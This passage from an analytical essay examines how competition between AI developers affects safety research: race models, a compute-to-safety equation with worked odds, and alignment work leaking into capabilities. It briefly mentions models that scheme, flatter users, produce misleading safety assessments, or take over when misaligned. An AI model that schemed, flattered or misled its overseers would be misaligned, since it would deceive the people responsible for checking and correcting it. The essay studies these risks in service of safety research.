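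The models also differ on how information about rivals affects racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help rivals notice sooner. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose only once, so the threat of retaliation can't restrain them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite an intermediate finding that revealing capabilities reduces risk except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

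Publishing research methods has a different effect from revealing how capable each company is. In Gan's model, if every company published its capabilities findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, so the effect would be weaker.

### What competition leaves unchanged

How well extra compute turns into safety depends partly on technology. Jensen and colleagues describe this with two equations:

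performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

In these equations, α and β describe how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ describes how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. A and B are constants. Safety means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds start at 4 to 1, and the developer quadruples its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1. If θ is 2, they fall to 2 to 1. Even with identical competitors, cheaper chips would therefore make a race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

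The difficulty of checking research doesn't depend on competitors either. Carlsmith distinguishes research with a clear score from research that people can only argue about, and a race doesn't change which kind a project is. A proof is no harder to verify during a race, and ending the race wouldn't make a conceptual argument about superintelligence testable.

Companies with the same lead can also get very different amounts of alignment research out of it. The handoff plan in *AI 2040* assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months, but *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* points out that how much work a cautious leader can safely automate depends on how well it has prepared. It also warns that a method may be safe even if no one can show that it is. An unprepared leader might spend a three-month pause writing tests that a prepared one could use from the start.

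A developer may also choose the wrong safety work for reasons unrelated to its competitors. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contrasts two kinds of company. A "rushed reasonable developer" cares about the right risks but has a competitor a year behind, so it chooses the measures that add the most safety for each unit of delay. Another company adopts safety measures mainly to satisfy its staff, outside assessors or regulators, so it has reason to choose whatever satisfies them with the least effort, which may do little to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. Ending the race would give this second company more time, but it would still choose safety measures for the same reasons.

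Even a developer with no competitors could trust a misleading safety assessment of the kind described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this possibility because, in its model, a team that chooses full safety always achieves it.

### When alignment work speeds up capabilities

Some research advances both alignment and capabilities. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives interpretability as an example and analyses a fund for alignment research whose results partly leak into capabilities. Leakage is tolerable up to a critical level, which is lower when a lot of alignment work remains and higher when deployment is far off. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that the fund pay only for projects whose measured connection to capabilities is well below that level.

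A simpler calculation shows why this limit exists. Suppose each month of capabilities progress creates two months of alignment work. If a month of alignment research also produces a quarter of a month of capabilities progress, it creates half a month of work and reduces the backlog by only half a month. If it produces half a month of capabilities progress, it adds a full month of work and the backlog doesn't shrink.

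Leakage also means that a rule reserving a minimum share of compute for safety could slow capabilities less than regulators expect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) tests a version of its model in which extra safety compute also speeds up capabilities. Of the features it varies, only this one changes how fast capabilities advance under a given rule.

Some researchers would welcome some overlap because they want AI to get better at the skills alignment research needs. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that improving these skills shouldn't be a priority now. Handing over conceptual research requires AI systems that are both good at it and trustworthy. More capable models will probably become good at research anyway, but developers still can't reliably prevent even familiar problems such as flattery.

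Better tools for checking whether models are safe could weaken the pressure to race. If checks were cheap and quick, a company would lose less by being careful, and if they revealed a real danger, its leaders would have more reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk of disaster makes pacing easier to sustain. Tools that let companies check each other would also make it harder to speed up in secret. But a check that wrongly reported a model as safe would increase the pressure to race, and even an accurate check could encourage companies to speed up if it found the model safe.

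### How competition affects each quantity

Competition affects the four quantities behind the relative rate to different degrees.

Racing directly affects alignment's share of resources, because a company can't use the chips it gives to alignment to stay ahead. For example, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team compute that it never delivered. Internal politics probably played a part too, so even alignment's share isn't purely a result of racing.

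Racing indirectly affects how much AI speeds up alignment research. Companies train their systems for work that helps them compete, and those skills may or may not carry over to alignment. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* allows a rough estimate of this effect. If alignment and capabilities research had the same score for companies' incentive to automate them, about a quarter of the gap between their overall scores would close. The quality of feedback, which depends mostly on the research itself, makes a much larger difference. The forecast also suggests giving safety researchers preferential access to AI systems, which a company could do without leaving the race.

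Competition also affects how much alignment work the next model requires, because it influences the design a company chooses. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain gives up readable reasoning to gain capability, and a company under less pressure might have kept it. But even that company could not control whether a sufficiently capable model would start to scheme, and scheming might increase the required work more than any design choice.

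Competition doesn't affect how hard it is to recognise a wrong result, as the UK institute's argument about misleading safety assessments shows. It does affect how much checking a company does and whether the company acts on what it finds. *Against racing to AGI* notes that much of safety research consists of evaluating risks, which is less useful to a company that can't hold back when the results are bad. An author who removed the race from a scenario would solve that problem, but would still have to decide whether the remaining developer could tell a sound safety result from a false one.
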